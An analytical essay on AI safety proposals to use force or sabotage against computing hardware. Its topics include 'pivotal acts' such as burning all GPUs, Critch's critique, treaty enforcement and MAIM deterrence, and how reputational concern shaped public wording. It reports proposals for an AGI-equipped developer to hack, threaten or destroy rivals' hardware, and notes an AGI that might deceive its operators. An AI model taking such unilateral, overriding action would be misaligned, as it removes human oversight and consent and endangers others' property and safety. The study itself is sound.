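# Reputational costs of AI safety proposals that involve force or sabotage

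## What were the proposals, and what counts as a reputational cost?

Several writers on AI safety have argued that preventing a catastrophe may someday require force against computing hardware: disabling chips, sabotaging a training run, or striking a data center. They disagree about who should do it and on whose authority. The public, officials and colleagues have criticized their proposals. Did fear of criticism change what these writers planned, or mainly how they spoke about it in public?

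Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. A superintelligence would be much more capable than humans at nearly all such work. The proposals focus on hardware because chips are easier to find and disable than ideas, and most large AI models train and run on one kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU).

### Why one safe project might not be enough

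Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism, that even if one developer builds an AGI that does what its operators intend, others can still build a dangerous one. GPUs are everywhere, he wrote, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a catastrophic system. He roughly estimated that five other actors would have the ability two years after the first. In his view, if all large companies held back, that would only delay the date, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He also argued that building something weak and harmless would not help, giving the example of a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a careless competitor from building a catastrophic system six months later.

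MIRI had described the same problem more mildly five years earlier. In the strategy notes to its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) reasoned backward from a good long-term future and concluded that humanity would first need a stable period to work out what it wanted. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI thought the most likely means was some new technology, which a careful project would develop using an AGI with only the capabilities the job required. The notes did not specify the technology or mention force. At least two readers took these steps for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrected them, explaining that the steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build AGI itself. Anyone inferring private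 plans from MIRI's early writing has to take that correction into account.

The step that ends the danger is usually called a pivotal act. It is a single large action, usually imagined as carried out with an advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic one. The definition on Arbital, a reference website where Yudkowsky explained such terms, is worded more broadly but is stricter in effect. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes that definition, which covers actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later and warns against stretching the term to cover anything merely helpful. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that improved public debate by posting well-informed arguments online would be welcome but not pivotal, because a careless developer could ignore it. He also denied that any "pivotal weak act" exists, arguing that any system powerful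 enough to stop every other project would itself be dangerous.

How pressing all this looks depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. An example with invented numbers shows why. A careful developer has a safe AGI, and a careless rival is six months behind. The time that remains for everyone else to respond is the rival's lag plus the time its system takes to grow from human level to catastrophic ability:

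time to respond = lag + takeoff time

Governments have five and a half years to respond if takeoff lasts five years, but only seven months if it lasts one month. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would arrive in time only in the first case. The careful developer's own system will have grown just as rapidly, and can perhaps do things that no government can. A fast takeoff therefore shortens the time for a collective response and concentrates power in one organisation, so a strategist who expects one will tend to see a single decisive act as both necessary and possible. Yudkowsky expected AI to move quickly past human level. His evidence was AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

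In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project would probably follow a safe one if the world allowed it, but he rejected the conclusion that the first developer should use its AGI to destroy other people's hardware. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation. This plan also depends on takeoff speed, because it needs a period in which systems are alarming enough to persuade people but still weak enough to control.

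Those outsiders might enact a compute limit, a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Yudkowsky proposed one in a 2023 article in *TIME*, with the ceiling falling over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A compute limit relies on a public rule instead of a lone developer, but the question of force remains because governments must still decide what to do when somebody breaks the rule.

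### Who would use force, and on whose authority

The proposals fall into four categories based on who acts and what entitles them to act, because the same data center could be the target of a company, an alliance, a hostile government or an individual with a bomb.

An AI developer acting alone has no authority beyond its own judgement. Critch described methods such a developer might use: hacking into competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware, running automated media campaigns to get them shut down by legal means, or making threats. He reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously advocated something of the kind, and others who joked about it. He added that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the view. One person's account of conversations is evidence that the idea circulated, but not of how common it was. Yudkowsky's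 stock example, burning all GPUs, also belongs in this category, though he said he did not advocate it.

States that enforce a treaty act under a rule they have agreed on and announced. Yudkowsky proposed this kind of enforcement in *TIME* and defended it at length three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Under MIRI's draft treaty, as he summarised it, the expensive specialised chips used for large AI systems would be kept in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy the data center with conventional weapons. He acknowledged that this was force, but argued that lawful force differs from other violence because people can learn the rules in advance and avoid it.

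Rival states that sabotage each other have no common rule to appeal to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers this case and describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Each state would be protecting its own survival. The means range from covert cyberattack to kinetic action (military or physical force), which the three authors treat as a last resort, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

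The remaining category is illegal action by private individuals, which none of these authors proposed. Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and much of the essay argues against such attacks. He wrote that if one researcher or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and continue, while the movement against superintelligence would lose public sympathy. A reader replied beneath the essay that predictable force and state force are not always the same, citing the English Parliament's war against Charles I, in which Parliament claimed to defend norms that the Crown was violating. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's reasoning, but it does not change the classification, which depends on who acts and by what authority, not on whether that authority is good.

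Treaty enforcement and sabotage are not always easy to distinguish. Yudkowsky gives the example of a North Korean data center built with stolen chips. If North Korea had never signed the treaty, its government could reasonably regard an American or Chinese missile as an attack by rivals. Advance warning would not distinguish enforcement from sabotage, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to communicate clearly how they would escalate. The remaining difference is that a treaty sets one rule that also binds the states enforcing it, whereas under MAIM each government decides for itself which foreign project threatens it.

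The main events span nine years. MIRI published its strategic notes in 2017. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* says its author began hearing the term "pivotal act" only in 2020, and that it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. *AGI Ruin* and Critch's criticism followed in 2022, and in March 2023 *TIME* published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM in March 2025. That year Yudkowsky was promoting a new book and calling for global and binding shutdowns, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. He posted *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on 13 April 2026.

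### Reputational cost and legitimacy

A reputational cost is trust, access, funding or allies lost because others think badly of a proposal or its author. The loss could be severe for a small organisation. When MIRI opened its 2017 fundraiser, it had raised about $3.16 million that year, including $1.25 million from one grantmaker, the Open Philanthropy Project. Losing that funder could have cost MIRI a large part of its income, though this is not evidence that any funder objected.

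A related idea is the Overton window, the range of policies a person can propose at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. Proposing something outside the window risks a reputational cost, and its size depends on the audience. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that every known pivotal act lay outside the window and that he expected them all to stay there. He was therefore aware of the problem before he reached a much larger audience through *TIME*.

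A legitimacy objection, unlike a reputational cost, doesn't depend on what others think. It holds that a given actor has no right to take an action. A proposal in Critch's essay can illustrate the difference. He supported developing devices that could disable hardware with an electromagnetic pulse in an emergency, such as an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, but he opposed letting AGI developers be the ones who plan to build them. If a company built the devices anyway and kept them secret, it would incur no reputational cost, because nobody would know. The objection that it has no right to destroy other people's property would still apply. If an international agency with a public mandate had the devices instead, the objection to a private company deciding for everyone would no longer apply, but newspapers might still ridicule the agency and politicians might avoid its staff.

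Critch gave both kinds of reason. Some of his concern property and consent, while others concern fear and distrust among neighbouring institutions, which are reputational costs in the ordinary sense. Critics of the *TIME* article also mixed the two. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, was likely to damage Yudkowsky's standing with readers who never considered whether governments may enforce a treaty.

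The distinction affects how to read any later change of position. A strategist who gives up a plan because it would be wrong, or because it would fail, is not responding to a reputational cost. Yudkowsky's stated reason for not wanting an AGI to burn GPUs was of the second kind, that the task would be needlessly difficult to make safe.

### What caution could change

Caution about reputation could affect a proposal's wording, the subjects its author is willing to raise in public, or the plan itself.

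A change of wording is the easiest to find, because the old and new texts can be compared. In the 2022 text of *AGI Ruin*, the holders of the first AGI must execute a "pivotal act". A later version on MIRI's website has "pivotal use" in the same sentence. The GPU example and the argument around it are unchanged, and the old phrase still appears a few points further down, so the replacement was incomplete. MIRI attached no explanation to the sentence. It may have wanted a less alarming phrase or a clearer one, and we can't tell which from the edit alone.

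When people avoid a subject, they leave less evidence to examine. In a long reply to Critch's second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), one writer complained that people in the field were too concerned with the Overton window to state their actual views. The writer guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act was necessary were unwilling to discuss it because they feared how the discussion would go. The writer knew the field, but this is still a guess, and people who stay silent are hard to count.

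The plan itself covers what an organisation builds, whom it hires, which partners it seeks, and what it would do if it had the means. Critch's second essay gives an example of a changed plan. He keeps the goal of a large change in humanity's course but changes who would bring it about. Several states and companies would each contribute a part, some designing the pulse devices and others installing them in their own territories, with no single institution imposing the result. A group that moved from a secret unilateral project to this arrangement would have changed its plan even if it kept the words "pivotal" and "shut down", whereas adopting Critch's vocabulary while still preparing to act alone would change only the wording. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need budgets, hiring records or internal documents, or at least a credible account from someone who had seen them.

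## Why did Yudkowsky use melting GPUs as his example?

Eighteen months before the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky explained why he used melting GPUs as his example, and his explanation shows that he already had public reaction in mind. On 5 September 2021, he and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, began a series of conversations on Discord about how hard it is to align an AI, meaning to make it do what its operators intend. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, and MIRI later published the transcript, which is the first post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Pivotal Acts* page.

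### What he told Ngo

Ngo asked what kind of AI Yudkowsky was thinking of when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered that, in his best case, there would be a period of roughly three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI, and they would have to carry out a pivotal act in that time. He wanted the least dangerous act that would work, but he thought it had to be powerful, because if people could do it without an AGI, they could do it now.

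He then said that no sufficiently powerful act was inside the Overton window of politics, "or possibly even of effective altruism", the charitable movement to which many AI safety researchers and funders belong. He called this a separate social problem and said he usually dodged it by using the example of building self-replicating nanosystems (microscopic machines that copy themselves), releasing them into the open air, and using them only to melt all GPUs.

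The example conveys how powerful an AGI would need to be. Someone who hears only that it must "prevent others from building a dangerous one" may picture a modest, harmless system, but melting every GPU on Earth would clearly take a very powerful one. Yudkowsky later used the example to test other people's alignment proposals, asking how each could align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, many proposals failed this test because the system they described was either too weak for the task or too powerful to align easily.

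He also had a technical reason never to carry it out. The nanomachines would have to work everywhere on the Earth's surface. The difficulties he listed in a reply to a reader included searching the whole planet for GPU farms, avoiding bacteria, and leaving people and vital infrastructure unharmed. AI systems usually learn from huge numbers of attempts, but he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. He concluded that some other act would be easier to align and that one should do that instead.

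Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had such an act in mind and that it, too, was outside the Overton window. He did not describe it, which let him answer anyone who said "How dare you?!" with "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." MIRI's editors wrote that they had redacted only the names of people who preferred not to be cited, so Yudkowsky evidently withheld the alternative in the conversation itself.

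Instead of asking what it was, Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, using an AI to make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Few people would find that shocking, so if it worked, Yudkowsky would have had no social problem to avoid. Yudkowsky rejected it on technical grounds. The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. Ngo doubted this because he thought an AI might become very good at intellectual problems, such as proving theorems, without acquiring goals in the outside world.

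About twenty minutes later, Yudkowsky said that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, he would be extremely interested, and the idea would immediately take priority over every other line of research. He would apparently have welcomed an uncontroversial act. He needed a deniable example because he believed, on technical grounds, that nothing mild would be enough. A reader who agrees with Ngo on the technical question has much less reason to accept that any shocking act is necessary.

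### An open gap between example and intention

The passage shows that Yudkowsky publicly named one act while preferring another, and that he did this partly to manage the reaction. Someone who heard only "I don't actually plan on doing that" might conclude that he had nothing comparable in mind, but anyone who reads the passage learns that he did. It is hard to call this deception, because he explained the method in a transcript that his own organisation published.

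Yudkowsky rejected melting GPUs for engineering reasons, not as a concession to critics. The act he preferred was, by his own account, about as far outside the Overton window, and he expected outrage but still thought it better. As of September 2021, caution about reputation had shaped his choice of example and what he left unsaid, but nothing in the passage suggests it had changed which act he favoured.

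That inference has limits. Yudkowsky mentioned "the other thing I have in mind," but nothing in his exchange with Ngo indicates how seriously he had worked it out. In a preface added that November, he also asked people not to write that his "main idea" was this or that, because such summaries were often incorrect guesses about his state of mind. He preferred that they report what he had said on a particular occasion.

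### The same device in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky repeated the example nine months later in *AGI Ruin*, which he posted on the online forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He wrote "burn" instead of "melt" but gave the same reasons for choosing the example, including that he wanted to have an answer ready for an indignant listener.

His prepared answer changed between 2021 and 2022, though. In 2021 he would have told the listener that he didn't plan to do it. In Yudkowsky's 2022 post he would say that he doesn't advocate it and that it is "just a mild overestimate" of the power required. He added in brackets that this denial depends on its being an overestimate. If burning all GPUs were the smallest sufficient act, it would be the correct answer, and he could no longer disown it.

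So the example has to involve close to the power actually required, or it would teach the listener nothing, but it also has to exceed that power, or the denial would be false. Some readers doubted that melting GPUs would be more than enough. In *Some thoughts after reading Artificial Intelligence*, the LessWrong user Swift_Spiral asked why burning all GPUs would prevent a dangerous AGI rather than delay it, since people could manufacture more chips or find algorithms that run on weaker hardware. Another reader predicted that the public would regard the act as terrorism, jail those responsible, rebuild the GPUs, and treat anything connected with AI safety as taboo.

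If these readers are right about a single burning, the example understates what is necessary. Yudkowsky could still say that he didn't advocate it, but only because the real act would have to be more drastic, which would not reassure people. One defender of the example took it to mean machines that stay in place and keep destroying new GPUs. On that reading, the example probably does overestimate what is necessary, but it also becomes a permanent worldwide ban enforced by one group's nanomachines, which is harder to defend politically than a single act of destruction.

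The 2022 passage no longer mentions the undisclosed alternative. Yudkowsky puts all real pivotal acts outside the Overton window, so readers can infer that any of them would be about as unwelcome as burning GPUs, but they don't learn that he had a particular one in mind. He may have left it out to avoid questions, or simply to save space, since *AGI Ruin* is a compressed list that covers dozens of other points.

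### Does the disclaimer reassure anyone?

One reader quoted the passage from the Ngo conversation and asked, "Has this reassured a single concerned person, ever?" The reader wrote that burning all the GPUs would be an act of war, and that somebody who objects to it will hardly feel better on learning that the speaker only wants something similarly extreme that is also outside the Overton window.

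Another reader replied that the indirection reassured them. They argued that people in policy discussions interpret a remark in light of its context and what it appears to recommend, so if Yudkowsky named the act he really favoured, listeners would hear a call to carry it out. In this reader's view, indirection makes it clearer that he is discussing theory and isn't advocating that specific intervention.

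Both can be right, because they address different worries. The disclaimer can reassure a listener who fears that Yudkowsky is urging people to melt GPUs, but not one who thinks that no AI developer has the right to destroy other people's property, however well its machines work. The second listener's objection is about legitimacy, and Yudkowsky's reason for ruling out the example, that open-air nanomachines are too hard to align, does not address it. If anything, he strengthens it by adding that his preferred act has the same political difficulty.

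When a reader asked which government would stand behind the team that melted the GPUs, Yudkowsky replied that the example was useful because, if "any children get indignant", he could give them "child-reassuring reasons" why nobody would really do it. He seems to have seen the disclaimer as a way to quiet people whose objection he did not respect. The tone of the reply would have given critics who saw it good reason to discount the reassurance.

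A commenter responding to *AGI Ruin* wrote that repeated talk of using an AGI to burn all GPUs made the AI safety community "seem thoroughly supervillain-y". The commenter also feared that somebody might try it with an AGI that was not up to the task, and that it would encourage developers to race, an argument close to the one Critch had made that spring. The commenter objected despite knowing that Yudkowsky was not recommending the literal act, since the comment describes the advice as "(metaphorically) burn all GPUs".

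In the discussion beneath the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AGI Ruin*, one participant attributed a milder defence to the blogger Scott Alexander, that a project far ahead of everyone else should carry out a pivotal act even if nobody ought to found a company for that purpose. Someone who wanted AI companies to go further argued that refusing to consider such acts treats sounding "weirdly extreme" as worse than human extinction. That argument is persuasive only if the extreme strategy makes extinction less likely. The commenter who complained about supervillains disputed that it does, expecting AGI to be at least twenty years away, takeoff to be slow, and governments to have time to monitor computing power while researchers improved alignment.

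One exchange suggests that the example did more harm than an honest description of an alternative would have. In the comments under *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), the user nullaogara wrote on 7 October that building an AI to carry out a pivotal act was not a good plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied on 15 October that a policy's seeming "a little odd" mattered very little compared with the death of everyone. He likened the situation to a fire, which a fire department should put out before asking for everybody's views.

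In the next reply, nullaogara explained that the term "pivotal act" suggested a single dramatic action, perhaps a coercive one, that secures safety forever, and that "burn all GPUs" was typical of what was wrong with it. In his answer to Critch, Bensinger had proposed a different act, which relied on AI able to run emulations of human brains. Nullaogara found this "much more reasonable", though they doubted that brain emulation would arrive before dangerous AI did. Yudkowsky had assumed that any sufficient act would provoke much the same indignation, and that he therefore lost little by naming one he could disown. But nullaogara objected far more to that example than to a proposal Bensinger had made in earnest. This is only one reader's reaction, and Bensinger's proposal may not be the one Yudkowsky was keeping to himself.

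### The questions nobody answered

The reader who had asked about government backing expected that, without the support of a major government or a coalition, the nearest authority would arrest the team and seize its AGI after the GPUs melted. Yudkowsky replied that a team with nanomachines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to, which would presumably make the team hard to arrest. But he admitted that he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into that position. The closest he came was imagining Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. Such a pact would give the developer one state's protection, but it would not be treaty enforcement.

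He said that solving alignment would still leave a "sociological problem" that he did not know how to solve, though it looked much less impossible. He didn't expect any current owner of a big AI laboratory, or its local government, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. In the same reply he mentioned "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see", again without saying what it was.

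The reader picked up the phrase and asked how he planned to communicate the idea to people who ought to know it, whether by writing about it in some deniable way or by having them ask him privately. The reader also asked whether the act had political problems similar to those of melting all GPUs, and worried that nobody would work on the political problem if people didn't realise how large it was. Finally, the reader doubted that a state as small as Singapore could protect the project, since larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI. The only reply was about Singapore, and suggested that threatening it would look less attractive if it had an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects.

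Yudkowsky had already partly answered the political question. He had told Ngo that the undisclosed act was outside the Overton window, and he had just told this reader that he expected no laboratory or government to cooperate knowingly with any pivotal act. Readers can infer that the act would be unpopular, but not whether it involves destroying property, threatening governments or something else. He gave no information about whether he had shared it privately, so an outsider can't tell from the exchange whether his colleagues at MIRI knew what the act was, let alone whether any of them would have approved.

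People also avoid this subject for reasons other than embarrassment. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one participant admitted keeping quiet about pivotal acts partly for fear that "the Bad Guys will Get Ideas", and partly because better-qualified people were presumably already considering such acts in private. Another replied that this caution had done more harm than good, and suggested thinking a sensitive idea through alone, then discussing it with friends over the encrypted messaging app Signal, and publishing only as its value became clear. A third thought many researchers ignored pivotal acts simply because they expected a slow takeoff and saw no need for them. Yudkowsky did not expect a slow takeoff, and he mentioned only the Overton window when he explained his example to Ngo. Public reaction is therefore the most likely reason he kept quiet about the alternative,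 though he may also have worried about who else would use the idea.

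## Can planning to use force harm a group before it acts?

Yudkowsky dealt with the likely reaction by naming an act he could disown. That helps only with harm that comes from what people hear. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, posted on 19 April 2022, some weeks before *AGI Ruin*, Andrew Critch argued that much of the harm has other causes. He asked readers to imagine an institution that plans to use AGI, or to help an ally use it, to shut down every other AGI project by force. He predicted that the plan would damage the institution well before it had an AGI to carry it out.

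Critch's argument depends on a difference between the harm a group suffers because people hear its proposal and the harm it suffers because it has organised itself around the plan. More careful wording can reduce the first kind of harm, and not talking about force can avoid it, but a group that keeps preparing to use force still suffers the second.

### What the plan does to the people who hold it

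Planning to use force can first harm a group through its hiring. A project that means to disable other people's hardware needs staff who want to do so or will at least tolerate it, so Critch expected it to end up with people who are adversarial toward the rest of the world. This assumes that recruits know about the plan. A founder who told only two colleagues could hire ordinary engineers, but would eventually have to tell them or act without their knowledge. It also assumes that people willing to use force against AI projects will be hostile more generally. Armies employ people who will use force and still cooperate with other institutions, but soldiers act under a public mandate, while an AI company's employees would have only their employer's opinion that the world needed saving.

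In Critch's account, a group that plans to use force can lose partners even if they never discover the plan. Staff who distrust neighbouring institutions find it hard to work with them in good faith, so those institutions withhold their support. This matters less to a group that expects its AGI to make it self-sufficient within months than to one that must find money, chips and allies for ten years.

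The staff then begin to distrust each other. A few founders can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but Critch thought it would weaken as the team grew and people moved to and from other institutions. A new employee who questions the plan sounds like an outsider, and colleagues start to wonder who will defect. Critch described the same problem from a chief executive's point of view in his follow-up of 17 June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Even an executive who cares nothing for rivals' rights has reason to worry that a developer willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might one day slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the employer.

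Critch also expected the team to make rash decisions. Once it had a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the project down or defend themselves, and they might cause the catastrophe they meant to prevent. Scott Alexander considered a similar worry in the discussion of *AGI Ruin*. He agreed that acting with an unsafe AI would be very dangerous, but thought a team could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. One possible reason, based on Critch's point about hiring, is that the team's members would be chosen partly for their willingness to act.

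### Why rivals would be afraid

Critch argued that other developers would learn of the plan through departing staff and other channels. They would fear for their property and their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. He expected frightened developers to become desperate and take more risks.

The plan could also give rivals a stronger reason to skip safety tests. Suppose a developer is considering six more months of testing, which might let another company finish first. The developer would lose some customers if that company left its competitors alone, but if the company intends to destroy their hardware, the developer would lose its whole project and any chance to try its own ideas about safety. This reasoning assumes that rivals believe the threat and respond by hurrying instead of calling the police or asking their government to intervene.

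One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought the group's original intention would hardly matter. An organisation with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would persuade its owners to carry out a pivotal act if that was a good idea and dissuade them if it wasn't. Rivals could foresee this, so the owners' earlier attitude should not affect the race. But this reassures only rivals who expect the leader's AGI to work as intended and to give advice they could accept. The argument also doesn't cover any effects on hiring and internal trust in the years before the AGI exists.

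Alexander's own proposal avoids more of the cost. It applies only to a developer that finds it already has the option. Such a developer has learned that AGI has arrived, that others are probably close behind, that takeoff is fast, and that existing regulation failed to stop even its own project. Alexander wanted a norm that a good person in this position should act. A company that only accepted this norm would not have to recruit people for their hostility.

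He also doubted that the norm would speed up racing. He argued that people who want to seize power will do so whatever the norm is, and that good people should be equally happy for any other good team to get there first. He admitted that "good" and "bad" were simplistic. But each developer probably considers itself the good team and is less sure about the others, so knowing about such a norm could frighten rivals almost as much as a declared plan.

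The mechanisms differ in who has to know about the plan before it does any damage:

| Mechanism | Who has to know | Does public silence prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring selects for hostility | Recruits | No |
| Partners withdraw | Staff, whose attitude partners notice | No |
| Staff distrust each other | Staff | No |
| The team acts rashly | Whoever controls the technology | No |
| Rivals become afraid and race | Rivals | Only until somebody leaks it |

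Only some of these harms are reputational. Partners withdraw and rivals become alarmed because they think badly of the group. The hiring problem comes from a lack of legitimacy, so the group can't solve it by improving its image. The project needs people willing to defy the world because the world has not agreed to the plan. An agency with a public mandate to disable dangerous hardware could recruit people who respect other institutions.

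### What Critch had seen

All of this is prediction, and Critch named no project that lost partners or staff after adopting such a plan. His evidence consists of his own recollections of how often people held the view. He had heard the argument from dozens of people. At gatherings of effective altruists and of the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong, he met people who said that some laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, they said that of course they didn't mean it.

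At least a dozen people told Critch in earnest that shutting down the other laboratories was the only morally right thing to do, and that it would not happen without force. Critch did not think this was the majority view in either community. He also wanted fewer ambiguous jokes, because a listener who can't tell that a remark is an exaggeration may be as frightened as if it were a plan. People who joke this way are harmed by what they say even though they intend none of it, and clearer speech would solve that problem.

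His impression that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not share the view rested on what people at successful laboratories told him, and a laboratory with such a plan would have had good reason to hide it from a critic. Even if he was right, three companies succeeding without the plan doesn't show that the plan would have made them fail.

### The same devices in other hands

Critch supported emergency pulse devices, which he preferred to explosives because they do less damage to everything else, but he opposed letting AGI developers plan to build them. He argued that such plans would cause fear and racing, and that an AGI which carried out or even designed a pulse attack might be deceiving its operators.

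The essay's examples of an emergency include "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". Idea A therefore covers force against a state, which could be treaty enforcement or sabotage by a rival, depending on who authorises it. The essay rules out the AI developer but does not specify who should authorise it.

An edit to the essay shows what Critch thought gives an actor the right to use such devices. He had originally written of "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A reader objected that "legitimate" can be used to attack something's status without saying what is wrong with it. The reader's example was calling a new COVID test illegitimate when the actual complaint might be that it doesn't work or that the regulator hasn't approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and replaced the word with a reference to "a broader base of consensual actors". For him, then,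 the objection to a lone developer is that nobody else has consented, however admired the developer might be.

Another reader thought the distinction avoided the hard part. The reader wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which they are worried about AGI and most organisations are not, and that telling them this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful, and thought it even worse to urge it on laboratories one has little influence over. Critch's answer to the political problem was that companies could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders before AGI arrives. The reader thought that doubting this would work was not a fallacy, only a more pessimistic view than Critch's. They disagree about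 whether governments will act, which can't be settled by considering reputation or legitimacy.

In the follow-up essay, Critch called the desired change a pivotal outcome, and the work of many institutions toward it a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any infrastructure that appeared to be running rogue AI. He asked readers to assume that this would be enough, and did not promise that humanity could coordinate well enough to build it. He argued only that a shared process would be safer, because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier, because it would not alarm everybody or require a laboratory full of people who think like villains.

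Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". This differs from the reason he gave Ngo in 2021, but the two are compatible, because he was candid about the scale of the act while evading the question of which act he preferred.

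The user anonymousaisafety made a similar point about the emitters. They believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosive warheads, so the immune system would be a network of missiles. They asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia, or if the alarm were false. If they were right about the technology, Critch's wording made the proposal sound milder than he intended, because a reader could approve of "pulse emitters" without realising that using them might mean firing a missile into another country.

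These replies do not refute Critch's case for sharing the decision. Even a network of missiles is less likely to make developers race each other if no developer controls it. But Critch compared a specific, frightening act with an outcome whose enforcement he did not specify. Another reader doubted that a shared process could achieve any sufficient outcome, and noted that with the usual pivotal act, it is at least clear why the world ends up safe, because nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI.

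### The cost of making the subject shameful

Rob Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but in a reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he objected to shunning the concept of a pivotal act and the people who think humanity needs one. He wrote that if the best idea sounds bad as a soundbite, people should have longer conversations about it.

He asked readers to suppose that humanity probably won't need a pivotal act but that there is a 10% chance it will. Stigmatising the subject might slightly improve the odds in the likelier case, but it would leave humanity unprepared in the other. On these numbers, stigma is worth having only if

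0.9 × benefit when no act is needed > 0.1 × harm when one is needed

The benefit must therefore be more than a ninth of the harm. Neither Bensinger nor Critch estimated either quantity. A researcher who disagreed with Bensinger gave a 2–5% chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance. Bensinger offered to encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously if the other side would do the same for pivotal acts.

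Bensinger also distinguished between a choice that is "safer" because it is less likely to cause a disaster and one that is "safer" because a disaster from any source is less likely to follow. He was mildly sceptical that refusing to attempt pivotal acts would make even the refusing project itself less dangerous, and much more sceptical that it would make humanity safer overall. He drew a comparison with the American regulator that blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but, in his view, allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. He expected careful AGI projects to be slower than careless ones anyway, and feared that extra institutions and committees would delay them further.

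This is a good answer to anyone who rejects pivotal acts because they sound extreme, but a weaker answer to the objection that intending to commit one does harm. Researchers can debate pivotal acts without preparing to carry one out. But Bensinger also wanted AGI projects to think the matter through in advance, since he expected a team that rushed into it at the last minute to do worse. Rivals who heard of such preparations might not care whether the company called them a contingency or a goal. His reply also doesn't address consent. A company may have no right to carry out a strategy even if the strategy is worth discussing and likely to work.

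Some advocates believed that the wish to look respectable had already affected private thinking. *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff* describes a "Serious Respectable Person Mindset" that discouraged people from considering pivotal acts, because the idea seemed weird and frightening once it was more than a thought experiment. According to the passage, alignment researchers often failed to ask what task they were aligning an AGI to do. If this account is accurate, caution about reputation limited the plans people considered as well as the ones they discussed. However, it is a general impression, with no example of a plan that anyone dropped.

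### Backlash against seeking power

Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, had a broader worry that covered lobbying and fundraising as well as force. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments, keeping research secret and favouring people worried about AI for jobs and grants. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups because it focused on results, felt unusual urgency and concentrated on elites.

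Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they often judge a policy by who ends up with more power. Ngo cited public criticism of billionaire funding, journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and the rise of an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. Kinder wording does little to reduce this suspicion, because the suspicion is about what the group stands to gain. He recommended informing the public, creating mechanisms against concentrated power, and giving up the belief that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome, since that belief leads people to try to control others.

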